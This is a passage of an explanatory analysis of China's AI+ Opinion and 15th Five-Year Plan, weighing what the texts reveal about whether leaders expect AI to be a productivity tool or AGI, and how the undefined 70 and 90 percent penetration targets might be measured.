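# China's AI+ Initiative and 15th Five-Year Plan: Do They Show That Leaders Expect a Tool or AGI?

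## What are the AI+ opinion and the 15th Five-Year Plan, and what is disputed about them?

AI+ is the Chinese government's programme for spreading artificial intelligence through the whole economy, sector by sector, with strands such as "AI + manufacturing" and "AI + healthcare". The programme appears in two official texts. The first is an opinion that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025 (the Opinion), with adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. The second is the 15th Five-Year Plan (the Plan), which sets economic and social policy up to 2030. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, approved the Plan in March 2026.

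Foreign analysts study both texts for evidence of whether China's leaders expect AI to be a powerful productivity tool or expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The texts contain little such evidence. The term AGI does not appear in the Opinion, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The Plan has half a sentence about exploring development paths for "general AI", and the Chinese term can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

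People have drawn opposite conclusions from this thin material. *The AI Plus initiative*, by the consultancy Trivium China, takes the Opinion at face value and concludes that Beijing is racing against an ageing population and a slowing economy, with AGI a side issue. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Party's planning apparatus and counts the Opinion as evidence. An online forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, says AGI gets half a sentence in a 140-page document because the drafters probably do not understand what it would mean.

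Commentators disagree even about how prominent AI is in the Plan. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone "remarkably subdued". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, that a broad industrial transformation is now organised around AI.

### How AI+ reached the Five-Year Plan

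The name "AI+" copies "Internet+", a 2015 campaign to bring older industries online. Cities were using the "AI+" label well before the central government adopted it. Hope (2025), in *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, traces versions of it from a 2016 action plan through a Shanghai pilot zone in 2019 to the Beijing city government's plans for "AI+health" in early 2020.

The AI+ initiative entered national policy on 5 March 2024, when Premier Li Qiang included it in his government work report to the legislature, according to Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024). In the text China Daily (2024) printed, the promise to "launch an AI Plus initiative" is a brief mention between a line on big data and one on digital industry clusters. The premier's report a year later went into more detail, mentioning large AI models, AI-enabled phones and computers, connected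 cars and intelligent robots, according to gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025).

The State Council then approved the Opinion on 31 July 2025, according to SESEC, a European standardisation project in China. It dated the document 21 August and released it on 26 August. In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its proposals for the coming Five-Year Plan (the Recommendations) at a meeting held on 20–23 October, according to Wikipedia's *15th Five-Year Plan*. The day after the meeting, the premier convened a session on drafting the Plan itself. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, write that the Recommendations moved AI from supporting the digital economy to being a central driver of modernisation.

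On 5 March 2026 Li Qiang told the legislature in that year's work report that the government had "moved ahead" with AI+, according to CGTN's *China continued digital, innovation-driven development in 2025* (2026). The legislature considered the draft Plan at the same session and approved it on 12 March. Xinhua released the full text the next day.

### Who writes these documents, and what authority they have

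The Party issues its Recommendations first, and the government drafts the Plan within them. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, presented the Recommendations to the Central Committee in person, in a speech published as Xi (2025), *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee*. In the 2026 work report, the State Council says it drafted the Plan "in accordance with" the Recommendations. The Party therefore chose any phrase that appears in both documents, and the ministries elaborated it. A phrase that appears only in the Plan was added during drafting, so it is weaker evidence of the leadership's considered view.

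Five-year plans rank among the most authoritative documents in Chinese policy. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter aisafetychina (2026), they shape bureaucratic incentives, budgets and regulatory agendas for years. The new Plan has 20 main indicators and 109 major projects. In March 2026 the premier reported that the government had met all 20 targets and completed all 102 major projects of the previous plan, so officials know that someone will check the new ones. The half-sentence on general AI, by contrast, has no number or date. Triolo adds that the plans long ago turned from real planning into high-level guidance, so a place in the text does not guarantee money.

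The government work report covers one year and sets near-term targets, such as GDP growth of 4.5 to 5 percent for 2026. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* indicates that the drafting group includes the State Council's research office. Johanna Costigan, an editor of the DigiChina forum, points out that the five-year document includes general AI but the one-year 2026 work report does not. This suggests to her that officials consider general AI worthwhile but not urgent.

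A State Council opinion is an instruction from the cabinet to the rest of the administration. This one is addressed to all provincial governments and ministries. It makes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, responsible for coordination and leaves local governments to adapt the programme to their own conditions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policymaking at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the NDRC also wrote the Opinion. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he ranks it below the 2017 national AI plan and the 2023 generative AI regulation, but above the many other AI rules and standards of the past eight years.

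Ministries then write versions for their own sectors. The National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration issued the first, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), in early September 2025. A manufacturing version followed, available in English from CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. It is much more concrete than the AI+ opinion and, for instance, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

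### Call and response

Unlike most American statutes, the Opinion barely specifies who must do what, under which authority or with how much money. Sheehan compares such documents to executive orders, but vaguer and with a far wider audience, and he calls the way they work "call-and-response". The leadership announces a grand goal for a technology and lists many things that might serve it. Officials infer that the Party's top leaders care about the technology, and that doing almost anything to advance it will bring better performance ratings and faster promotion. Companies and investors follow, hoping for subsidies and favourable treatment.

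Sheehan's examples followed the 2017 AI plan. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan (about $437,000) on software to track people through security cameras. A middling engineering university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered research subsidies to firms that moved in. No central document had ordered any of these projects. Sheehan thinks many such projects were plainly wasteful, but that the campaigns of 2015 and 2017 together had a real effect. He grants that nobody can fully separate that effect from growth that was coming anyway.

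The numbers in such documents work the same way. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the Berlin institute MERICS, Arcesati treats the Opinion's adoption targets as aspirations meant to show Party cadres and firms where to direct their efforts.

If the Opinion is a call to officials, its text covers what the leadership wants officials to do. A county Party secretary can buy diagnostic software for the local hospital but can do nothing comparable about AGI, so a document addressed to every province would probably leave AGI out whether or not anyone in Beijing expected it. The Opinion's first sentence aims for "revolutionary leaps for productive forces", which would be strong language in an American policy paper, but it is less informative than it looks because grandiose openings are normal in documents of this kind.

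### Terms that the dispute depends on

The choice between "tool" and "AGI" leaves out transformative AI, which is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Someone could expect many specialised systems to remake industry over thirty years without expecting a machine that can do nearly everything a person can. In its explainer on AI+, quoted by Trivium China, the NDRC leans toward this view, describing the aim as raising AI from "a technical tool" to a "core engine" that restructures production.

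A general-purpose technology is one, like electricity, that keeps improving and raises productivity in many sectors. Kong and Li report that the Recommendations place AI in this class, and Arcesati argues that Party leaders see it as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, as distinct from its invention or improvement. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University whom Trivium China cites, points out that a general-purpose technology delivers its economic benefits only when small and medium-sized firms in countless sectors adopt it. A government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology therefore has reason to write mostly about diffusion, whatever it believes about frontier AI.

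"New quality productive forces" is Xi's phrase for growth that comes from technology and efficiency instead of more labour and capital. In April 2025 he called for giving them a more prominent strategic position in the new Plan period. The closest economic measure is total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain.

Take a factory with 100 workers. If it hires another 100, buys machines for them and doubles its output, the extra labour and capital account for the whole increase, and total factor productivity has not moved. Suppose instead that the factory keeps the same 100 workers on the same hours with the same machines, and output rises by 10 percent because software now schedules the production line better. Labour and capital explain none of that rise, so all of it counts as total factor productivity. For a whole economy, statisticians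 subtract from output growth the growth of labour and of capital, each weighted by its share of income:

growth in total factor productivity = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth)

As an illustration, if labor and capital have equal shares, output grows by 5 percent, the workforce shrinks by 1 percent and capital grows by 6 percent, the remainder is 5 + 0.5 − 3, or 2.5 percent. Chinese planners watch the remainder closely because a shrinking workforce subtracts from growth. AI can also raise output without adding to the remainder. If the factory gets its 10 percent by buying robots, part of the gain counts as capital.

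### Expectation, priority and public wording

People arguing over these documents often conflate what leaders expect AI to become, what leaders want from it now, and what they choose to say in public. Evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

Sheehan's claim is mostly about the leadership's priorities. Money, chips, talent and bureaucratic energy are scarce in China, and a programme like AI+ will be the Party's largest effort to mobilise them. Directing them to applications leaves less for other goals, so the choice probably reflects what the leadership wants most. Another analyst, Julian Gewirtz, suspects that the public talk of applications is a smoke screen for a hidden AGI effort. Sheehan takes this suspicion seriously and says it "can't be ruled out". But even if he is right about priorities, that doesn't settle whether or when leaders expect AGI. A planner who expects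 AGI in five years and one who expects it in fifty both face a shrinking workforce this decade, so both have reason to want AI in factories. A planner who doubts that AGI will ever arrive might still fund some research in case the doubt is wrong.

Public wording is the easiest of the three to observe but the least reliable guide to the other two, even when it includes the word "AGI". Trivium China recalls that after Mark Zuckerberg declared the metaverse the technological frontier, Chinese policymakers adopted the term within a year, then mainly supported industrial uses of virtual reality. It predicted in 2025 that they might treat "AGI" the same way. After the half-sentence on AGI appeared in the plan, Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interpreted the verb "explore" as a hedge by people unwilling to tie national strategy to a contested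 concept.

Johnson gives good evidence that AGI has some priority, since he shows that the state has paid for AGI research. The science ministry and the city of Beijing backed an AGI institute in 2020, and the city adopted measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Trivium China would probably not object, since it also notes that state-backed institutions run frontier projects. Johnson further claims that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable. He cites an AGI software centre that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024, a Shanghai programme of April 2025 that names subfields of AGI, Xi's call the same month to seize the advantage in AI, the success of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty. The centre and the programme are again evidence of priority, since a government can pay for research whose success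 it doubts. The Alibaba statement is evidence of what the company's chief executive thinks. The speeches by Xi that Johnson quotes are about AI in general, and Johnson concedes that the one from 2018 did not use the term AGI.

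## What does the AI+ opinion tell China to do with AI?

After a preamble and targets for 2027 and 2030, the State Council's Opinion sets out two lists. The first, which takes up more of the text, covers six fields where officials and companies should use AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The second covers eight supporting tasks on which all six fields depend, such as supplying data, computing power and trained people. In an interview that appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, an official of the NDRC, the planning agency, says the first list responds to demand for applications and the second to the need for foundational capacity. The two should reinforce each other, with research giving firms new products to launch and demand from firms giving researchers problems to work on.

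### The six fields

The opinion lists science first. The State Council wants large AI models for scientific research, open datasets to train them on, and AI upgrades for the country's major research facilities. Some of this is meant to speed up fundamental discoveries, and some to turn discoveries into products faster, for example in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and sixth-generation mobile networks. Trivium China thinks science comes first because breakthroughs there would help with every other goal on the list. The opinion also asks philosophers and social scientists to study how AI affects human judgement and ethics. Trivium China connects this with aligning AI with human values. That is a generous reading, since the instruction covers AI's effects on people and a theory of "AI for good", but includes nothing on how to make a model do what people intend.

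The opinion's most distinctive instruction for industry is to cultivate AI-native firms, "whose underlying architectures and operational logic are based on AI". An insurer designed from the start around software that assesses claims, with staff to handle the exceptions, would probably qualify, but one that just added a chatbot to its website would not. Existing manufacturers should use AI at every stage from design and pilot testing to production and service. Farmers should get AI-driven breeding, drones and robots, and service companies should try combining unmanned and human service.

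The consumption instructions cover products that households might buy, including intelligent assistants, companionship apps, and smart terminals (devices with AI built in, such as connected cars, phones, robots and wearables). The State Council also wants AI combined with the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. According to Trivium China, the gains from AI in science and industry will probably take years to show, while the government needs households to spend more now because the property market is in crisis and exports look shaky. If so, this part of AI+ is largely a stimulus for demand, and it would make sense whatever China's leaders expected AI to become.

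Under livelihoods, the State Council wants intelligent agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human guidance, in jobs that are dangerous or short of labour. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses 智能代理 for "agents" in this passage but 智能体 in the adoption targets. English translations use "agents" for both, although the two terms may not refer to quite the same systems. The livelihoods section also covers job protection, AI teachers and study companions, help with diagnosis in local clinics, and a role for AI in emotional comfort and care of the elderly.

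On governance, the opinion calls for officials to use AI to run and supervise public bidding and tendering, and in government services that identify what residents need and handle the paperwork from start to finish. It also calls for a public safety system that covers "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots", but Trivium China says it does not know what this means. Trivium is more confident that a passage on using AI to identify information and handle risks online refers to censorship.

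In the heading over part of this field, the State Council promises "human-computer symbiosis", but not everyone in China likes such language. Shi (2025), in *Three Research Topics on "Intelligent Society"*, published in the national newspaper *Guangming Daily*, objects to treating people and machines as equal partners. Shi, a professor at Northwest A&F University, considers even an agent that perceives, decides and acts by itself to be an extension of human abilities and therefore a tool. This is an academic's view of the society planned for 2035 in the Opinion, and the State Council did not include any such definition of AI in the document.

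The sixth field, global cooperation, is mostly diplomacy. The State Council describes AI as an "international public good", promises open-source technology and help for poorer countries, and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Most of this repeats China's earlier international proposals on AI governance.

### The eight supporting tasks

Seven of the eight tasks concern something other than the models themselves. For data, the State Council wants high-quality datasets designed with applications in mind, better property and copyright rules, and the lawful release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects. It also suggests paying data owners according to how much value their data adds. Trivium China explains that agencies, companies and individuals currently gain little from sharing data, so valuable datasets in government, science and industry go unshared.

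The task on computing power covers AI chips, the software that developers need to use them, very large computing clusters and a national network to pool capacity. The network builds on an existing programme that puts data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap, to serve the crowded east coast. Trivium China finds the attention to software more interesting than the attention to chips. Nvidia's CUDA tools make it easy to train models on Nvidia hardware, and Huawei's alternative lags well behind, so a competitive Chinese chip would not be enough.

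The government will set up national pilot bases to improve the environment for applications. The NDRC official in Geopolitechs describes them as shared platforms for fields such as manufacturing, healthcare, transport, finance and energy. Each would offer standard computing, data and models, so a hospital, for example, could try out a diagnostic system without having to assemble its own. The State Council also wants rules that tolerate failed trials. Without them, officials and managers of state firms may avoid anything that could go wrong.

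One of the document's most specific ideas, in the open-source task, is that universities should count students' contributions to open-source projects towards their course credits. Trivium China traces Beijing's enthusiasm for open source to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose success convinced Beijing that giving technology away can win users abroad. The talent task ranges from AI lessons at every level of education to stock options for employees firms want to keep. It also encourages researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories", without naming any.

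The opinion combines law and finance in one task, most of which is about money. The State Council promises more financial and fiscal support, long-term "patient capital" and the use of government procurement, but it gives no amounts. It also wants better ways to evaluate state investments in AI. Trivium China takes this as a sign of worry about waste, because state-backed funds that invest heavily in weak firms leave less for good ones. On law, the State Council commits only to advancing legislation "related to the healthy development of AI", and it names no bill or date.

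The problems that the NDRC official lists help explain the choice of tasks. They are too much emphasis on hardware, fragmented applications, little open-source activity, mismatches between supply and demand, and "last-mile" trouble in getting systems into use. All of these are problems of adoption, and the list does not include a lack of sufficiently capable models.

### The model clause

The task on models is four sentences long. In the first, the State Council says it will strengthen basic AI theory and "support multi-path technology exploration and underlying model architecture innovation". It then calls for more efficient ways to train and run models. Another sentence covers new uses, complex tasks and a better experience for users. In the last, the council calls for better ways to assess what models can do.

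"Multi-path technology exploration" means trying several technical approaches to AI rather than relying on one. The clause doesn't specify the approaches or what they should lead to. Trivium China interprets it as an attempted "end-run" around American chip controls, through training systems that need less computing power and energy. That interpretation fits the sentence on efficient training well, but fits the one on theory and architectures less well. A government might also support research on theory and architectures because it doubted that today's large language models could lead to much more general systems, even if it could buy all the chips it wanted. Four sentences are too few to tell which motive mattered more.

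The model clause also takes up less than 3 percent of the document, by a rough line count of the Chinese text. Adding the task on computing power brings the share to 6 or 7 percent. The six fields take up about 57 percent, and the eight supporting tasks about 28 percent.

This count somewhat understates the interest in advanced research, because the Opinion puts the large scientific models under science and the "uncharted territories" under talent. The count shows what the State Council wanted officials to focus on, but it doesn't measure spending. A single large computing cluster could easily cost more than the software for a great many county offices, and the Opinion has no budget for either.

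The terms general AI (通用人工智能) and superintelligence do not appear in the Opinion. Trivium China calls this a "glaring omission". The drafters had probably noticed that AI was becoming more general. The day after the Opinion came out, Zhang and Huo (2025) wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, that AI had moved from specific tasks in specific settings to general tasks, and could now "infer by analogy". Zhang Yaqin is a professor at Tsinghua University, but Huo Fupeng runs a centre on innovation at the NDRC, which coordinates AI+. They present AI's growing generality as one reason to spread it through the economy, not as a step towards a machine that could do nearly everything a person can.

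In the Geopolitechs interview, the NDRC official argues that AI+ allows "the certainty of AI applications" to offset uncertainty in the technology and in the external environment, which presumably includes American export controls. On this view, planners who cannot tell how far AI will advance, or which chips they will be able to buy, can still count on uses that already work. Planners could accept this argument without believing that AGI is far away.

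### The risks on the list

The eighth task is security. The Chinese word for it, 安全, covers both accidents and deliberate harm. The State Council names three risks. The first is black-box models, whose workings are opaque, so a doctor who gets a diagnosis from one cannot check how the model reached it. The second is hallucination, when a model produces false statements that look like facts. The third is algorithmic discrimination, or bias, for example if a hiring system marked down applicants from one province for no good reason.

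All three are faults in systems that people already use. The clause doesn't mention loss of control, in which people could no longer correct or stop an AI system, or describe a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. But the drafters left room for other risks by ending the Chinese list with 等, "and so on". They also asked for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, which officials could use for a wider range of dangers.

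The State Council uses the word "controllable" in the Opinion's general requirements and again under global cooperation, where it wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". The word could refer to preventing AI from escaping human control, to reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, or to both, because Chinese officials also use it for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. *Opening a New Chapter in China's Intelligent Development with "Artificial Intelligence+"* (Zhou, 2025), the NDRC explainer that calls AI a "core engine", uses the phrase 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", and discusses the resilience of supply chains in the same sentence. Zhou Min is a deputy director of the State Information Center, and the NDRC published the essay on the day the Opinion appeared.

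The State Council prescribes an "inclusive and prudent" approach to regulation that sorts AI applications by category and level of risk. It also wants to improve the existing system under which developers file their products with the state and undergo security assessments. The security clause does not mention loss of control. This is weak evidence about whether the leadership worries about loss of control in other settings, because one would expect the security clause in a programme for putting AI into clinics and factories to be about faulty applications.

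### What AI+ adds to Internet+

Much of the Opinion has a precedent. In July 2015 the State Council (2015) issued guiding opinions on "Internet Plus" to move the internet from consumption into production. USITO's *State Council Provides Guidance on the "Internet Plus" Action Plan* lists eleven actions, including manufacturing, agriculture, energy, finance and e-commerce, and mentions 25 supporting measures. The eleventh action, AI, covered computing power for deep learning, training databases of images, sound and maps, and products such as smart household goods, driver assistance, wearables and robots.

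A three-year plan for AI followed in 2016 to put that action into practice. The summary in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* mentions smart homes, self-driving cars, wearables and robotics, and the Opinion's list of smart terminals nine years later is nearly the same. The complaints are also similar. In 2015 the State Council thought that traditional firms knew too little about the internet and internet firms too little about traditional industries. In 2025 the NDRC official complained that understanding of AI was uneven and that what suppliers offered did not match what users needed.

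The State Council's 2015 text is firmer in one respect. It lists the ministries responsible for each action, with the lead ministry first, while the Opinion assigns a job by name only to the NDRC. But the 2015 text's objectives for 2018 and 2025 had no adoption percentages like those for AI+.

Officials and analysts mostly say the programmes differ in that the earlier one connected things, while AI+ adds intelligence to them. Geopolitechs gives the example of food delivery apps such as Meituan, which connected diners with restaurants and riders but didn't change the food. Ride-hailing likewise matched passengers with drivers without changing the car. Zhang and Huo write that AI+ keeps these connections and adds "cognitive capabilities", so that technology moves from passing on information to applying and creating knowledge. In a hospital, the internet lets a patient book an appointment and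 a radiologist send a scan to a colleague. AI can also examine the scan and suggest a diagnosis.

Zhou argues that Internet+ brought "quantitative change" by making existing activities faster and more efficient, while AI+ will bring "qualitative change" because machines will be able to analyse and decide for themselves. Parts of the Opinion support this, including the instructions to improve the decision-making of industrial systems and to use AI in disaster command. Other parts, such as promoting smart home devices, would fit into the 2015 Internet+ programme.

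The contrast with Internet+ is also less sharp in the original documents than it seems in hindsight. People remember Internet+ for food delivery and ride-hailing, but in 2015 the State Council already wanted much more than connection, including smart factories, intelligent industrial robots and software that could understand speech and images.

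## What would count as 70 or 90 percent penetration?

The Opinion contains only two numerical targets, and both are adoption rates. The State Council wants the penetration rate of new-generation smart terminals, intelligent agents and other applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 (新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%), and the same rate to exceed 90 percent by 2030. For 2035 it gives no figure and says only that China will have fully entered a new stage of the intelligent economy and intelligent society.

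The Chinese term, 普及率, means the share of a group that has or uses something. CSET's translators wrote "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the measure is the same for both years. The translators also left out "and other applications", as did China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), the summary on the government's English website. SESEC instead wrote "next-generation AI applications such as intelligent terminals and agents". In that version, devices and agents are only examples, so a plain chatbot or a translation app might count too.

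The grammar allows another reading, because 应用 can mean "applications" or "use". Officials in the city of Chongqing seem not to have worried about this, since their AI+ action plan (2025) leaves the word out of its goal for 2026 but includes it in its goal for 2027.

### Is it 90 percent of the economy?

The State Council's Opinion applies the 90 percent target for 2030 to devices and software, and does not mention a share of GDP, of industries or of work. If nine in ten Chinese adults carried a phone with a built-in assistant, an official could declare the target met even if every steelworks in the country ran as before. Many readers outside China know the target from a headline by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025). His article is more careful, describing the deployment of applications across 90 percent of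 "wide swaths" of the economy, but that doesn't match the Opinion either.

The 70 percent figure is easy to misread as applying to six key fields, because the State Council calls for "broad and deep integration" of AI with those fields just before giving the figure. Lin (2025) makes this mistake in a Chinese state newspaper article, *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, and reports that AI applications "in six priority areas" will pass 70 percent adoption. That would be hard to calculate, because one of the six fields is global cooperation and it isn't clear what 100 percent of global cooperation would be.

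Sheehan asked several people, including some Chinese people with a background in law or policy, whether the rates apply to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text doesn't settle the question. The leadership clearly wants to spread AI through the whole economy, but it has not set a numerical target for this.

### The missing definition

As of early October 2026, neither the NDRC, the National Bureau of Statistics, nor any ministry appears to have published a numerator or a denominator for calculating these rates. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also found no guidance on how China will measure AI penetration.

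Local officials have set targets for the rate anyway. In its action plan of December 2025, Chongqing promised to pass 70 percent in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 percent in 2027. The city's planning commission then included the rate among 16 indicators in a draft AI+ plan for 2026–2030. It gave 2025 values for 11 of them, such as 340 high-quality datasets, but printed a dash for the penetration rate. It also classed the target as "anticipatory", a label that Chinese planners use for results they expect but do not strictly oblige officials to deliver. The binding indicators all concern security, such as the share of illegal content in training data. Chongqing's final plan, issued in July 2026, keeps the goal of more than 90 percent by 2030. The city had thus promised to beat the national timetable without knowing its current rate, which makes sense if the target is a way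 of showing enthusiasm.

Chinese planners have defined adoption rates before, in the government's list of 5G targets. The rate for individuals is the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population, with a goal of 85 percent. A phone user counts if the operator's billing system shows them using the 5G network at the end of the period. The rate for industry is the share of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in production or operations, with a goal of 45 percent. The planners call the rate for people 普及率 and the rate for firms 渗透率. The Opinion uses 普及率, so if the NDRC followed the same usage, the AI+ targets would be shares of people. This is weak evidence, though, because the NDRC may not have chosen the word with 5G in mind.

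The statistics bureau can also ask firms about AI. Its survey rules for the digital economy (2026) allow fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 500,000 yuan in serious cases, for companies that refuse to supply data. The bureau's team in Hefei, a city with a large AI industry, recently questioned 200 manufacturers about their use of AI, according to 魏 (2026). A similar national survey would be expensive but possible.

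Officials have made more progress on defining the devices. Since 2023, companies have sold "AI phones", "AI computers" and "AI glasses" without any shared test of what makes them intelligent. The think tank CCID complained, in an article summarised by Huanqiu (2026), that sellers overuse the label and often advertise products in ways that have little to do with what they can do. Several ministries have since launched national standards that define and grade the intelligence of AI devices and set out how to test it, according to 赛迪研究院 (2026), the institute behind the think tank. A ministry could now count every phone above a certain grade towards the 70 percent, for example, but none appears to have done so. The NDRC and the market regulator also issued a guideline on AI measurement in 2026. According to Huanqiu's report on the guideline, it covers matters such as whether a diagnostic algorithm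 is reliable, so it would not help anyone count the hospitals that use one.

Sheehan, who reads such documents as calls for officials to act, considers the targets too vague to measure and "more gestural than actual". The missing definition and Chongqing's behaviour both support him. His claim that the targets are "borderline impossible" to hit is harder to accept, because officials have never defined the rate and can choose a definition under which they have already met the targets.

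### One thousand firms, several answers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, staff at 720 use a chatbot, perhaps to draft emails. At 90, an agent handles a whole order unaided, from reading it and checking the stock to booking a lorry and sending the invoice. Penetration is 72 percent if using a chatbot counts, which passes the target for 2027, but only 9 percent if the firm must have an unaided agent.

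The choice of denominator can change the result just as much. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 firms are large, and 60 of the 90 firms with agents are large firms. An official who counts only large firms can report that 60 percent use agents, although the figure for all 1,000 firms is 9 percent.

The penetration rate also depends on whether a firm must adopt everything on the Opinion's list of "smart terminals, agents and other applications" or just one item. A firm that gives its managers AI phones but has no agents would count only if one item is enough.

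For devices, officials would also have to choose whether to count products sold or products in use. Suppose people replace a quarter of all phones each year, and half of the new ones are AI phones. AI phones then have 50 percent of sales, but after one year they make up only about 12.5 percent of phones in use. A manufacturer could also add an AI assistant to millions of older phones through a software update, and officials would have to decide whether those phones now counted as "new-generation" terminals.

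### The figures so far

The closest thing to a national adoption rate comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that has surveyed internet use since 1997. CNNIC puts the number of people using generative AI at more than 700 million, or over 50 percent, at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The Chinese report, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), describes these figures as estimates and calls the rate 普及率, the same term as in the Opinion. At the end of 2025, there were 602 million users, and the rate was 42.8 percent, up 25.2 percentage points in a year, according to *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026).

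Even with this well-established series, people confuse the denominators. TechNode's *China's generative AI user base hits 515 million, doubling in H1 2025* (2025) says 36.5 percent of internet users used generative AI in June 2025, but 515 million is 36.5 percent of China's whole population of about 1.41 billion. The two denominators give very different rates. TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026) puts the number of internet users at 1.125 billion at the end of 2025, so the 602 million generative AI users at that time were 43 percent of the population but 54 percent of internet users.

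If CNNIC's rate were the measure, the 2027 target would look quite ordinary. The rate rose a little over 7 points in the first half of 2026, and three more half-years at that pace would bring it to about 72 percent by the end of 2027. The pace may well slow, since younger and better-educated people adopted the technology first and the rest may be harder to persuade.

The 2030 target would be harder to meet. Only about 80 percent of the population is online, so well over 100 million more people would have to come online before 90 percent of the population could use generative AI. Ninety percent of internet users would be about 1.01 billion people, or 72 percent of the population. If the target counts internet users, China would reach roughly the required rate in 2027 on the current trend.

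But CNNIC counts people who use generative AI, while the Opinion's targets are for terminals, agents and similar applications. Most of the use CNNIC found is fairly simple. About 76 percent of users ask AI questions, 47.8 percent use it for images and video, and 32.5 percent use it for work summaries, minutes or slides, according to Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026). None of these categories requires an agent. A head count also treats someone who occasionally asks about a recipe the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

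The evidence for devices is poorer. CNNIC reports that 38.7 percent of internet users bought smart devices online in the past six months. According to Global Times, 20.2 percent bought wearables, a category that includes wireless earphones, and 18.2 percent bought phones, tablets or similar products. These figures leave out purchases in shops and devices people already owned, and they do not separate phones with serious AI functions from those without. Chongqing's draft plan lists 10.6 million AI computers, or 19.4 percent, but this appears to be a share of the computers made in the city's factories, not of computers sold or in use in China.

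Surveys of firms don't measure the target any better. The market research company IDC found that more than 60 percent of leading Chinese companies had begun to put generative AI into core processes such as research, customer service and marketing. "Leading" excludes most of the country's firms, and "begun" could mean a single trial. The figure also covers generative AI in general, so it can include companies that use no agents. The experts Hope cites describe current AI+ projects as superficial. That would be consistent with IDC's figure, since a company can start using AI in a core process without changing much about how it works.

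Anyone surveying the use of agents would still have to decide which ones to include. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the security company 360 (2026) distinguish enterprise agents, which companies build into their operations, from consumer agents. If a survey included both, an assistant that orders someone's lunch and a system that handles an insurer's claims could count towards the same 70 percent.

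### What a target for breadth can reveal

In August 2025 the drafters set targets for most of some population to be using smart terminals and agents by 2027, so they must have expected AI to be useful and cheap enough for very wide use within about two years.

How much more the drafters expected of agents depends on the missing definition. If an agent must finish a process unaided, a target of 70 percent in two years implies great confidence in the technology. If any app with an assistant qualifies, the drafters needed to expect little more than the products they could already buy. In the line that 赛迪研究院 quotes from the 2026 work report, the premier calls for new-generation smart terminals and agents to spread faster but gives no percentage or definition.

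The targets cannot show how capable the drafters thought AI would become. A penetration rate cannot exceed 100 percent, however good the technology gets. If 90 percent of a country's firms use agents in 2030, those agents might do 2 percent of the firms' work, mostly paperwork, or 60 percent of it, including research. The penetration rate would be 90 percent in both cases, so a planner who expected either outcome could have written the same target.

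For the same reason, the slower rise planned after 2027, 20 points in the three years to 2030, doesn't show that the leadership expects AI to level off. Any adoption rate has to flatten as it approaches 100 percent. The lack of a figure for 2035 is just as ambiguous. Arcesati summarises the goal for that year as "ubiquitous deployment", though the State Council doesn't use those words. The drafters may have thought that further gains above 90 percent weren't worth counting, or they may not have wanted to guess what AI would look like in ten years. They may also have chosen the date to match the Party's existing goal of basically achieving "socialist modernization" by 2035.

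Learning what planners expect AI to do would require targets for how deeply it is used, such as the share of working hours that agents take over or the length of the tasks they can finish without help. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry is a better test of success than the number of robots deployed. Output per worker would probably be very different in the two versions of 2030 above.

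## What do the Party's recommendations and the final Five-Year Plan say about AI?

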